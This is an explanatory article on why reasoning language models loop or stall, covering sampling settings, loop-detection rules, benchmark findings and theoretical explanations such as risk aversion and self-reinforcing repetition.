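# Looping and stalled reasoning in heavily optimised AI systems

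## What looping and stalling are

Looping is a failure in which a language model keeps repeating the same text, often until it reaches its output limit. Stalling is a broader failure in which the model keeps reasoning or acting without getting closer to finishing. Both affect reasoning models in particular, which write out a long "chain of thought" before they answer.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) includes a long example of looping from OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small open reasoning model. The model was working on a problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a US high-school contest. In the problem, twelve letters are randomly grouped into six pairs, and each pair is written as a two-letter word with its letters in alphabetical order. The question asks how likely it is that the alphabetically last word contains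 G. The model counted the possible pairings correctly, then restated in varying words that the letters of each pair are in alphabetical order. It restated the question and returned to the pairs, where its wording varied less and less until it was repeating "so the word is the two letters in order" without ever leaving the loop.

One explanation is that training a system hard towards a goal also makes it get stuck. The return of severe looping with reasoning models gives this some support. But Pipis and colleagues found that larger models within a family loop less, which is hard to explain this way. The question of whether optimisation is the cause also arises, over longer periods, for agents that repeat an action, models that learn from their own outputs and programs that try to improve themselves.

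### How a language model writes

A language model works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate piece of code, the sampler, picks one token and appends it, and the model then computes fresh probabilities for the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of single steps:

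$$P(x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})$$

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that each chosen token becomes part of the context for the next prediction, so a phrase that has appeared twice can make a third copy more likely, and that no step of the procedure checks for repeated paragraphs.

The sampler's settings matter a good deal here. Suppose, as an invented example, that the text so far ends "so the word is the two letters in" and only four tokens can follow (a real vocabulary has many thousands).

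| Next token | Model's probabilities | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| order | 0.60 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| alphabetical | 0.25 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| their | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| a | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.49 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.85 | 1.27 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same text always gets the same continuation. Here, "alphabetical" never appears, although the model assigns it a probability of one in four.

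Temperature reshapes the probabilities before the draw. If $u_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$ (its logit), then at temperature $T$

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

which amounts to raising each original probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. At temperature 0.5 the four numbers are squared, giving 0.36, 0.0625, 0.01 and 0.0025. They add up to 0.435, so "order" ends with 0.36/0.435, or 0.83. A temperature above 1 does the reverse and flattens the distribution. Greedy decoding is the limit as the temperature falls to 0.

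Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches $p$, discards the rest, and rescales the probabilities of those it keeps. With $p = 0.9$, the top two tokens total only 0.85, so the sampler also keeps the third and discards "a".

The bottom row gives the entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is 2 bits when four tokens are equally likely and zero when one token is certain.

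The order in which the sampler applies these settings also matters. With a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.8, applying the temperature first gives "order" a probability of 0.83, which meets the top-p threshold alone and leaves the sampler with one candidate. If the sampler applies top-p first, two tokens remain, and "alphabetical" still has about a 15% chance after the temperature step. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, note that two common programs use different orders: llama.cpp truncates first by default, while the Transformers library applies the temperature first. They call a loop position with only one remaining candidate "locked".

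### From GPT-2 to reasoning models

Top-p sampling began as a remedy for loops. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed it under the name nucleus sampling and compared it with other decoding methods on GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters. For each method, the model generated 5,000 passages of at most 200 tokens, each continuing the opening of a web document. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of the outputs got stuck repeating a phrase, compared with 0.36% under top-p at 0.95 and 0.28% of the human-written texts. Sampling from the full distribution also avoided repetition (0.22%), but the text drifted into nonsense because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens have enough combined probability to derail a passage.

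Holtzman and colleagues argued that a better search for high-probability text would not fix the problem, because human writing has a much lower probability per token under the model than the text that probability-maximising methods produce. They conjectured that people avoid stating the obvious, so they don't write the most predictable text. They therefore predicted that larger models with the same word-by-word training objective were unlikely to solve the problem.

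That prediction has held up only in part. Pipis and colleagues recount that looping grew milder as models became larger and as developers improved the data for instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. In their own greedy-decoding tests several instruction-tuned models looped very little, though Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct were exceptions. Greedy decoding is the very setting that undid GPT-2, so changes to the sampler can't explain the improvement. (The comparison is loose all the same: GPT-2 was continuing web pages, and these models were solving contest mathematics.)

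Reasoning models came later, and developers usually train them in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. It then learns to imitate worked solutions, using the same next-token objective. This second stage is called distillation when another model, the teacher, wrote the solutions. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, was distilled from QwQ-32B, a model roughly twenty times its size. The third stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, and training raises the probability of the attempts that pass. In the basic version, the reward depends only on the final answer, so a long, indirect solution gets the same reward as a direct one with the same answer.

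Real training recipes are messier. Liquid AI's model card for *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, a reasoning model that runs in under a gigabyte of memory, lists 28 trillion tokens of pretraining and several stages of reinforcement learning. The company's blog post on the model adds that it introduced reasoning traces during "midtraining", before the imitation stage, and that a round of preference training followed, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse responses.

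Severe looping returned with this kind of training. Pipis and colleagues found that in the Qwen and Phi-4 families, the instruction-tuned versions barely loop while the reasoning versions loop a lot. They suspect the cause is the content of the chains of thought. Worked reasoning is full of restating, backtracking and checking, all of which return to points the text has already covered.

("Looped transformers", a term that turns up in the same literature searches, are an architecture that passes its data through the same layers several times. They have nothing to do with this failure.)

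### Failures by time scale

At the shortest scale, looping occurs within a single output. A verbatim loop repeats the same span word for word. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) distinguish numerical loops, where digits cycle, from statement loops, where whole sentences do. They found numerical loops in every kind of model they tested, while statement loops were common in reasoning models and rare in the others.

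In a semantic loop, the model repeats an idea in different words. Pipis and colleagues give a second trace from OpenThinker3-1.5B, on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The model fixed the last digit, then added up the other digits as though it no longer counted. This forced the last digit to be 0, which the problem rules out. The model identified the contradiction, restarted, made the same mistake and reached the same contradiction, and did so about five more times.

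In *What gets a reasoning model stuck on one result?*, on OpenAI's developer forum, lmccall posted a small model's list of software tools. The model, "5.4-mini", lists the tool Repotoire in line after line, each time with a slightly different remark, such as "stop looping" or "already used, so move on". The output reaches one other tool, Depwire, then returns to Repotoire. This is a single undated post, but it shows that a model's remarks about a loop can be part of the loop.

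Wavering is a narrower pattern in which the text switches between rival answers without settling on one. In the letter-pair trace, the model wavers briefly over the pair (D, C), giving the word as DC, then as CD, then raising the question again. In excessive reconsideration, the model keeps re-examining its work after it has reached an answer. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this by counting "reflection episodes", stretches of text that verify, revise, challenge or restart an earlier conclusion. One to five episodes that move the solution forward count as effective reflection. More than five count as excessive if the later ones repeat the same doubts, even if the answer is right. The threshold of five is a convention, and cases where the count and the progress suggest different labels go to a further review.

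One of these patterns can turn into another. Duan and colleagues grouped the sentences of looping outputs by the model's internal state and found that the groups began to recur in a cycle before the wording did. The letter-pair trace similarly moves from restatement to verbatim repetition at the end.

Loops also occur at the larger scale of agents, which are language models that call tools and act on the results. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier one, with identical arguments, and returns the same observation. In one of the paper's runs, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it had found, so it got the same coordinates each time. A repeated call that returns something new doesn't count as a loop, which is sensible because checking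 twice whether a job has finished is ordinary work. Thresholds also vary for agents. *DeLoop* requires only one repeat, whereas OpenHands, an open-source agent platform, flags an agent as stuck after four identical results in a row.

An agent can also stall without repeating any call exactly. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* describes a log from the summer of 2025 in which Google's Gemini failed several times to fix a bug, then made more than 20 further attempts. Its commentary grew steadily more despairing, and the stall across actions ended in a verbatim loop, with "I am a disgrace" repeated 86 times in the final report. The log comes from one Reddit user, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* records similar reports from June to early August of that year, and a Google product lead attributed the behaviour to an "infinite looping bug".

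The longest scale spans rounds of training or self-modification. Models that train repeatedly on model-written text can lose diversity and accuracy (model collapse), and a program designed to improve itself may stop finding improvements. Both can happen without any single output repeating itself. At every scale, the system's output becomes part of its later input. A token enters the context, an action enters the history, and an output enters the next training set. This similarity is only weak evidence of a shared cause, so the cause at each scale needs its own evidence.

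### Deciding that an output loops

Most people would agree that the letter-pair trace is a loop, but classifying thousands of outputs requires an automatic rule, and researchers' rules differ considerably. Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens occurs in it at least 20 times. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, a July 2026 post, uses "doom loop" to mean a verbatim loop that runs until the context window is full, but its detection rule requires only that a section repeat four times over at least 60 characters. For a persistent loop, Zhang and colleagues require that the response reach the length cap and that its most frequent short phrase (two, three or four tokens) take up at least twice the share of the text that such a phrase does in normal responses.

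Suppose a model writes one twenty-token sentence ten times in a row, then moves on and gives its answer.

| Who | Rule | Does this output loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Pipis and colleagues | A 30-token sequence occurs 20 or more times | No (it occurs 9 times) |
| Liquid AI | A section repeats 4 or more times over at least 60 characters | Yes |
| Chen and Wang | A span of 4 or more tokens occurs 5 or more times in a row, covering at least 60 tokens | Yes |
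| Zhang and colleagues | Length cap reached, with recurring text | No |
| Holtzman and colleagues | A phrase of 2 or more tokens repeats 3 or more times at the end | No |

The rules differ partly because they serve different purposes. Liquid AI wants to find the exact token at which a loop begins, to train against it, and a low threshold detects the loop early. Pipis and colleagues want to count failures, and a low threshold would misclassify healthy text as looping. But their rule can miss loops with long units, because a loop with a unit of $L$ tokens meets it only after $19L + 30$ tokens. That is 410 tokens for the twenty-token sentence and 9,530 for a 500-token paragraph. Under their budget of 30,000 tokens, the rule cannot detect a loop whose unit is longer than about 1,600 tokens.

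Some thresholds are based on the task. Duan and colleagues call a run of digits a numerical loop when the repeats add up to more than 500 tokens, because no problem in LoopBench, their set of 700 loop-prone tasks, needs more than 500 digits. This allows for tasks such as long division, where a correct quotient can have recurring digits. Any rule that matches wording will miss most semantic loops. The lines in the Repotoire list, for example, vary too much for the 30-token rule to catch them.

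Papers therefore report different looping rates, even for the same model. Pipis and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled reasoning model, loops in 49% of responses to AIME problems, while Duan and colleagues found 6.67%. Pipis and colleagues used greedy decoding with no repetition penalty on the 2024 and 2025 contests. Duan and colleagues used temperature 0.6, a mild penalty on tokens already used, and a different detector, and they tested only the 2025 contest. These results don't show how much of the gap comes from the detector and how much from the sampler or the problems. On LoopBench, Duan and colleagues measured a rate of 62% for the same model.

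Pipis and colleagues tested how much the detection rule affects measured looping rates by applying several rules to the same models at temperature 0. Small changes to their own rule made little difference, but QwQ-32B's looping rate rose from 4% of responses when the rule required 30 tokens to appear 20 times to 49% when it required 10 tokens to appear 10 times. They read responses that only the looser rule had flagged, and nearly all were false alarms, such as a derivation that kept reusing one algebraic expression. The choice of rule can also reverse a ranking. OpenThinker3-1.5B loops more than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B under the loose rule (84% to 64%) but less under the strict one (30% to 37%).

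## Why reasoning models start to loop

Pipis and colleagues applied their strict rule to nine open reasoning models. Each model wrote 20 answers to every problem in the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. All nine looped at low temperatures, and they looped less as the temperature rose. Two groups of models covered several sizes, and at temperature 0 they looped in these shares of their answers:

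| | 1.5B parameters | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, with its teacher QwQ-32B in the last column | 30% | 10% | 4% |

Larger models looped less, and the OpenThinker3 students looped far more than their teacher. Both patterns held on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

The best clue to the cause is that students loop more often than their teacher. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as often as the teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B loops over seven times as often as its teacher, QwQ-32B, so most of its loops must come from places where their probabilities differ. Pipis and colleagues call these differences "errors in learning". Their evidence is limited to one teacher, since they did not test DeepSeek-R1, which taught the other group of students.

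Hard problems also produce more loops. For each model, Pipis and colleagues took the five problems it solved most often and the five it solved least often from each 15-problem exam, based on its accuracy at temperature 0.8. They then compared looping at temperature 0. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hard problems and 13% of its answers to the easy ones. Because a looping answer is usually wrong, measuring difficulty at a temperature where loops are rare helps keep the loops themselves from making a problem look hard. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), a study of reasoning in many languages, does not measure difficulty separately from looping. It reports that Qwen3.5-4B repeated itself most on the tasks where it scored worst, which could mean that difficulty causes loops or that loops cause low scores.

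The two Phi-4 reasoning models were exceptions and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, began to present it and then endlessly repeated lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text". They got as far as presenting an answer more often on easy problems. A hard step can't explain a loop that starts after the reasoning is over, so difficulty is at best one cause among several.

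### Whether larger models loop less

Duan and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant correlation on LoopBench between looping and the number of parameters. They concluded that the problem lies in how models generate text and that limited capacity plays no clear part.

LoopBench has seven kinds of task, and GPT-5 wrote 100 examples of each. Three kinds are long arithmetic: square roots, long division and Newton's method. The other four require a model to track a changing state over many steps: the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, logic puzzles about what other people know, and paths through a grid with obstacles. Every task comes with the instruction to write out each step.

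At temperature 0.6, reasoning models fell into statement loops on 4% to 45% of the tasks. No base or instruction-tuned model exceeded 3%. Numerical loops were common in all groups, at 9% to 30% for reasoning models and 14% to 25% for the others. Commercial models from 2025, tested with their providers' default settings, did better but still looped. Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of tasks in its thinking mode and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%, while MiMo-V2-Flash reached 23.4%. Nearly all of the commercial models' loops were numerical.

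The claim about size looks different once the two kinds of loop are separated within each family. These are the LoopBench rates for the two families of reasoning models that Duan and colleagues tested at three sizes:

| Model | Statement loops, T = 0.1 | Statement loops, T = 0.6 | Numerical loops, T = 0.1 | Numerical loops, T = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61% | 45% | 31% | 17% |
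| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45% | 37% | 30% | 19% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45% | 36% | 21% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10% | 10% | 25% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 5% | 30% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8% | 4% | 33% | 26% |

In both families, the largest model has fewer statement loops than the smallest. Statement loops are the kind that resembles what Pipis and colleagues found in contest mathematics, so the two papers' results roughly match on this point. Numerical loops in Qwen3, however, become more common with size. Decoding settings don't explain the disagreement, because the overall loop rate for the distilled Qwen models falls with size at all three temperatures that Duan and colleagues tried.

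The effect of size is also hard to see when comparing models from different families, because training evidently matters at least as much. Three of the reasoning models on LoopBench have 8 billion parameters, and at temperature 0.6 they looped on 41%, 29% and 15% of the tasks. That spread is wider than the gap between the 7B and 32B versions of the distilled Qwen model, which looped on 62% and 50%.

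The tasks themselves may be responsible for some of the loops. Duan and colleagues print one sample of each kind, and three of the seven have problems:

- The square-root task asks for 700 decimal digits of the square root of 99,980,001, which is exactly 9,999. The correct answer therefore ends in 700 zeros. At one digit per token, that exceeds the detector's limit of 500 tokens, so a model that answers correctly counts as looping.
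- The path task asks for a route from (0,0,0,0) to (9,9,9,9) in steps that change one coordinate by 1. It blocks every point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3, apart from the start and the finish. Each step changes the total by 1, so every route has to cross a total of 3, and no valid route exists.
- In the logic puzzle, sixteen logicians stand in a four-by-four grid. Each can see the other numbers in their row and knows that the row adds up to 50. Any of them could work out their own number by subtraction in the first round, yet the puzzle states that nobody manages it for 35 rounds.

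Three samples are too few to show how many of the 700 tasks share these flaws, but they suggest why size might not help. A larger model that calculates the square root to the last digit is more likely to trigger the detector than a smaller one that gives up. And on a task with no solution, a model can finish correctly only by declaring the task impossible, which requires giving up on the question as posed.

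Newer measurements support both sides. *Jais 3* (2026), the November technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, covers a much wider range of sizes than either paper. Its developers sampled 9,183 answers from each model, at temperatures between 0.1 and 0.6, on a mixture of chat, code and mathematics prompts, and checked them for loops with Liquid AI's detector. After fine-tuning, the loop rate was 31.1% at 0.9 billion parameters, 15.9% at 3.7 billion, 14.1% at 7 billion, 6.5% at 32 billion and 5.4% at 375 billion. A sixth model, which has 36 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion for any one token, looped in 9.9% of answers, between the 7B and 32B models. Later training reduced the rate to between 0.2% and 1.1% for all six, and the smallest model then looped least.

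*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case. Its experiments used eight prompts that asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long lists of facts, such as every episode of *The Wire* or all 88 constellations. Each prompt ran eight times at temperature 0.7.

| Gemma 4 model | Loops with thinking on | Loops with thinking off |
|---|---|---|
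| E2B | 6 of 64 | 7 of 64 |
| E4B | 6 of 64 | 8 of 64 |
| 26B | 6 of 64 | 4 of 64 |
| 31B | 13 of 64 | 1 of 64 |

The larger models looped less with thinking off, but the largest model looped most with thinking on. Given a longer output limit, the two larger models often proposed and rejected the same episode title repeatedly. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that a missing fact sustains the looping, although their experiments don't establish that. The sample is small, and the researchers chose prompts that were known to cause trouble.

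Loop counts also depend on the detector. On the same 400 outputs from Qwen3.5-4B, Liquid AI's detector found 181 loops and Lazaridis and colleagues' detector found 74. The trend within one model family under one detector is therefore much better evidence than a comparison between papers.

On that evidence, larger models tend to loop less when the training is similar and the larger model can do more of the task. The advantage shrinks or disappears when models of every size are stuck. Pipis and colleagues similarly suggest, about their own results, that there may always be problems hard enough to make a model loop, however large it is.

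### A hard step beside an easy one

Pipis and colleagues give two explanations for why difficulty can lead to repetition instead of a wrong answer. They call these risk aversion and temporally correlated errors.

Risk aversion can arise wherever the training text sometimes advances the reasoning and sometimes restates earlier material. The term means only that the model gives restating a higher probability than any particular step forward. In the letter-pair problem, a step forward would have been noticing that the last word can contain G only if no pair has both its letters between H and L. The easy alternative was to restate how the words are formed.

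Their Proposition 3.1 makes this exact. Suppose there are $n$ kinds of context, all equally common, and each has its own correct "hard" action $a_i$. In a context of kind $i$, the training text takes $a_i$ with probability $1-p$ and an "easy" action $a_0$, the same one everywhere, with probability $p$. Now suppose the learner can't tell the kinds of context apart and has to use one set of probabilities $q$ for all of them. Its average training loss is

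$$\ell = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

A loss of this form is lowest when each $q$ is proportional to the weight in front of its logarithm. The weights already add up to 1, so the best the learner can do is

$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

The probability of moving forward is split among several hard actions, so the one easy action can be more likely than any of them. If the easy action has probability $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$ hard actions share the rest equally, each hard action has probability 0.14. Greedy decoding then picks the easy action, even though the training text moved forward 70% of the time. If that action leads back to the same situation, the model will repeat it indefinitely.

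The switch happens once $n$ exceeds $(1-p)/p$. At $p = 0.3$, three confusable steps are enough. Even if the training text revisited earlier steps only 5% of the time, twenty confusable steps would be enough.

Training the learner in the proposition for longer on the same objective would not change how much it loops, because it has already minimised its loss perfectly. It loops because it cannot distinguish one context from another. A learner that could, trained on the same text with the same objective, would give the correct action a probability of 0.7 and would never loop under greedy decoding.

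Pipis and colleagues tested the idea with small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on an artificial task adapted from work by Bachmann and Nagarajan. The model receives the edges of a graph in random order. A start node leads to a root, and five separate paths, or spokes, run from the root. One spoke ends at the goal. The model must write a walk from the start to the goal, one node at a time. At each node, the walks in the training data move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3.

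Most of this is easy to learn. Jumping back only requires copying the start node, and along a spoke there is only one edge to follow. At the root, the model has to choose among five edges by working out which spoke leads to the goal. A Transformer with 85 million parameters is large enough to represent the solution, but training fails to find it. The model should therefore give a probability of about 0.14 to each spoke and 0.3 to the reset, as in the example above.

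Temperature changes what such a model does at the root. The following figures apply the temperature formula to those six probabilities:

| Temperature | Chance of resetting | Chance of taking the right spoke | Average resets before leaving the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Never leaves |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.4 |

A higher temperature gets the model away from the root sooner, but the five spokes stay equally likely, so it picks the right one only a fifth of the time.

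The trained model behaved much like this. Under greedy decoding, it often alternated between the start and the root until it ran out of tokens. It reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, below the 20% expected from guessing. At temperature 0.2, it returned from the root to the start 6.16 times on average and reached the goal in 19.83% of cases. It looped somewhat less than the calculation predicts, partly because its probability of resetting tended to fall over repeated visits.

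In a second version, the training walks sometimes took a wrong spoke, reached its end and went back to try again. This gave the model a way to recover from bad guesses. At temperature 1 it reached the goal in 72.25% of cases, while a perfect learner with the same token limit almost always succeeds. The model's walks were also 2.74 times as long as the perfect learner's, at 67.4 nodes against 24.6. Pipis and colleagues therefore call raising the temperature a stopgap. It breaks up the loops, but the model still gives the right step too little probability and has to find it by chance. Similarly, among the real models, the OpenThinker3 students hardly looped at high temperatures, but their answers remained much longer than QwQ-32B's.

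Shorter spokes made the choice at the root learnable, and the loops went away. Pipis and colleagues then used this easier graph, with a larger set of node labels, to test the effect of model size. Under greedy decoding, the 12-layer model never returned from the root to the start. A 2-layer model did so 10.35 times per walk on average, and a 1-layer model 52.96 times. So limited capacity can produce the same loops as a training failure. The small models also overestimated the probability of a reset, which the proposition doesn't cover. At the root, the 1-layer model gave it an average probability of 0.745 and the 2-layer model 0.472, although the training walks reset only 30% of the time.

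Risk aversion would also explain why the restating and backtracking in chains of thought make reasoning models loop more than instruction-tuned ones. A model can only fall back on an easy action if that action appears in its training text. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes a long-running disagreement between researchers who trace repetition to the training text and those who trace it to the trained network. In this case both are needed. The training text contains occasional backtracking, which becomes the most probable choice when the network fails to learn the harder step.

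(These are corrected results. A reader, Taehyun Kim, found that the code for the graph experiments had mishandled the filler tokens used to pad sequences, and Pipis and colleagues retrained the affected models. Some figures changed, but the main conclusions did not, and the tests on real language models were unaffected.)

### Mistakes that come back

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. For their second explanation, Pipis and colleagues kept the same graph but changed the training walks. Each walk now followed a random one of the five spokes from the root to the end. If the goal wasn't there, the walk returned to the start and followed a random spoke again. Each trip visits six nodes and has a one-in-five chance of finding the goal, so a walk visits about 30 nodes on average.

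A perfect learner would give each spoke a probability of 0.2, and the trained model came close, with errors of around 0.05. But its top choice stayed the same from one visit to the root to the next 80.46% of the time, so under greedy decoding it kept going back down spokes it had already found to be dead ends. The most visited spoke in each walk received 11.84 visits on average, and the model reached the goal in only 44.43% of cases. Errors this small would have done little harm if they had varied at random, because a different spoke would have come out on top at each visit.

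The model's preference must be present in its learned probabilities, because copying its own earlier choice can't explain the result. Its second choice also stayed the same 60.29% of the time, and greedy decoding never takes the second choice, so there was no earlier example of it to copy.

Here, the model reached the goal about 99% of the time at every positive temperature that Pipis and colleagues tested. At temperature 1, its walks averaged 29.56 nodes, almost the same as the 29.92 in the training data. Sampling worked well because the model had learned nearly the right probabilities. Whether a higher temperature is a real fix or a stopgap depends on the size of the error in those probabilities.

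A small change to the training walks removed the greedy loops. Once a walk had tried a spoke, Pipis and colleagues lowered that spoke's probability by 0.1 on later visits and shared the difference among the untried ones. After one failed trip, the failed spoke has a probability of 0.1 and the other four have 0.225 each. That gap outweighs errors of about 0.05. Under greedy decoding, the retrained model reached the goal every time and never took the same spoke twice. For real models, this suggests that teachers' worked solutions could be chosen or edited so that each return to an earlier decision leads to a new approach.

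The two effects can also combine. In another experiment the graph had ten spokes, and the training walks took the correct one with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. Suppose the model can't tell the spokes apart until it has tried one. After a failed trip, it can recognise that spoke as wrong, and it gives it the 0.125 probability that wrong spokes had in the training walks. The remaining 0.875 is spread over nine indistinguishable spokes, or about 0.097 each, so the spoke that just failed becomes the most probable single choice. The model looped heavily in this setting, reaching the goal in only 15.0% of cases under greedy decoding, compared with 79.8% at temperature 1. Although the training walks strongly favoured the correct spoke, the model returned to a known mistake simply because it was the one option it could identify.

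### Swapping the teacher in

To connect the graphs with real reasoning, Pipis and colleagues went back to the two AIME traces from OpenThinker3-1.5B. They cut each trace off at a critical point and had both the student and its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue from the same text.

They cut the letter-pair trace just before its final loop. Under greedy decoding, all five of the student's continuations looped again, while none of the teacher's five did. The teacher's continuations followed two lines of reasoning, one of which reached the correct answer while the other missed a case. This fits risk aversion well, since it was possible to make progress from exactly the same text.

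The trace about numbers divisible by 22 looks more like a persistent error. Pipis and colleagues cut it off where the model first reached its contradiction. The teacher found the mistake immediately in all five continuations and then solved the problem. The student repeated the mistake two or three more times before finding it, then got stuck at a later stage.

They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at two temperatures and asked GPT-5 to judge which ones made real progress. The last row of the table comes from a later cut in the divisibility trace. By then the original run had left its first loop and was listing sets of three digits that add up to 17. It had found all three sets but kept rechecking them.

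| Where the trace was cut | Student, T = 0.7 | Student, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 0.7 | Teacher, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter pairs, before the final loop | 1 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Divisibility, at the first contradiction | 19 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Divisibility, in the final loop | 10 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 42 of 50 |

The student assigns much less probability to moving forward than the teacher does, as the theory predicts. Raising the temperature narrows the gap in all three places but doesn't close it.

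This evidence is still far from showing that the two mechanisms cause most loops in practice. It consists of two traces from one small model, judged by another model. Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that several forces probably act at once, and that they can't list all the actions open to a real model or measure the probability of each, because the same step can be worded in countless ways. The graph also differs from ordinary text in that each action is a single token, so greedy decoding compares whole actions. In text it compares only the next token, and several possible steps forward may begin with the same one. Their probabilities would then add up at that token, which could let the model start a new step even when restating is more probable than any one of them.

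When Pipis and colleagues ran greedy decoding from the cut in the last row of the table, all five of the teacher's continuations looped, as did the student's. The teacher, QwQ-32B, had no trouble with the same problem when it took over earlier. By the later cut, its context included a long stretch of text in which the student had already repeated itself several times. The teacher may have learning errors of its own, but Pipis and colleagues also suspect that the confused text led it to loop.

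## Why repetition reinforces itself

QwQ-32B looped only when it continued text in which its student model had already repeated itself many times, but the texts it continued also differed in other ways. Better-controlled experiments show that repeated text makes further repetition more likely.

The feedback begins when a model writes the same span twice, perhaps because of a learning error. When the model starts the span a third time, the context already contains two places where these words led to the same continuation, so the model gives that continuation a higher probability than before. The sampler is then more likely to pick it, which adds a third copy to the context. With each round, the probability concentrates on the loop's next token and the entropy falls towards zero.

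This can turn a short repetition into an endless one. Suppose one copy of a sentence leads to another 50% of the time. If that chance stays fixed, ten further copies will occur about once in a thousand attempts. If the chance of stopping instead halves with every copy, the chance of continuing rises from 50% to 75% to 87.5%, and ten further copies will occur about 29% of the time. A million further copies will also occur about 29% of the time, because the model almost never stops after the first ten.

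### From Markov chains to planted copies

An early mathematical account left this feedback out. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, treated writing as a Markov chain, in which the next word depends only on the current one. If $B_{ij}$ is the probability that word $j$ follows word $i$, the chance of being back at word $i$ after $k$ steps is the diagonal entry $(B^k)_{ii}$. They combined these returns into an "average repetition probability":

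$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\mathrm{tr}(B^{2k})}{(\zeta n)^k}$$

Here $\zeta n$ is the average number of words that can follow a given word, and the exponent is $2k$ because a loop of $k$ steps must occur twice to count as repetition. Under greedy decoding every word has exactly one successor, so $\zeta n = 1$ and $R$ can grow without limit. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the repetition to "high-inflow" words, which are likely to follow many other words. Merging each such word with the word before it into a single token reduced repetition in translation and language modelling.

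Later work has weakened the case for inflow. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* followed models' top choices from random two-token starts, with only the last two tokens as context. In 12 of the 13 models it could compare, the most common endpoint was in the top tenth of words by inflow. But these endpoints were common words, and when each was compared with 50 words of similar frequency, its inflow stood out in only one model.

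A Markov chain also has no memory of how many times it has repeated a loop, so another repetition is as likely after a hundred as after one. Fu and colleagues extended their result to models with longer memory, but only by assuming that the wider context adds small random changes that average out to zero. Self-reinforcement doesn't fit that assumption, because it pushes the probabilities in one direction.

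In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how repeating a sentence changes the probability of its tokens. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text and gave it sentences repeated up to 100 times in a row. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of randomly chosen tokens. When a sentence appeared for the second time, over 90% of its tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The probabilities kept rising with further repetitions and then levelled off, even for the random strings.

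The probabilities of real sentences started higher, rose faster and soon levelled off at a high value. Greedy decoding produces very probable sentences, so its output is especially prone to this effect. The evidence is causal because the researchers set the number of copies and changed nothing else.

Planted copies may still differ from loops that a model enters unprompted. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) compared the two in Pythia, a family of open models. They gave Pythia-1.4B the openings of 16,000 human-written sentences, and 82% of the openings led to repetition under greedy decoding. For each of these loops, they also wrote a second prompt containing only two copies of the repeated text, and both prompts produced the same words.

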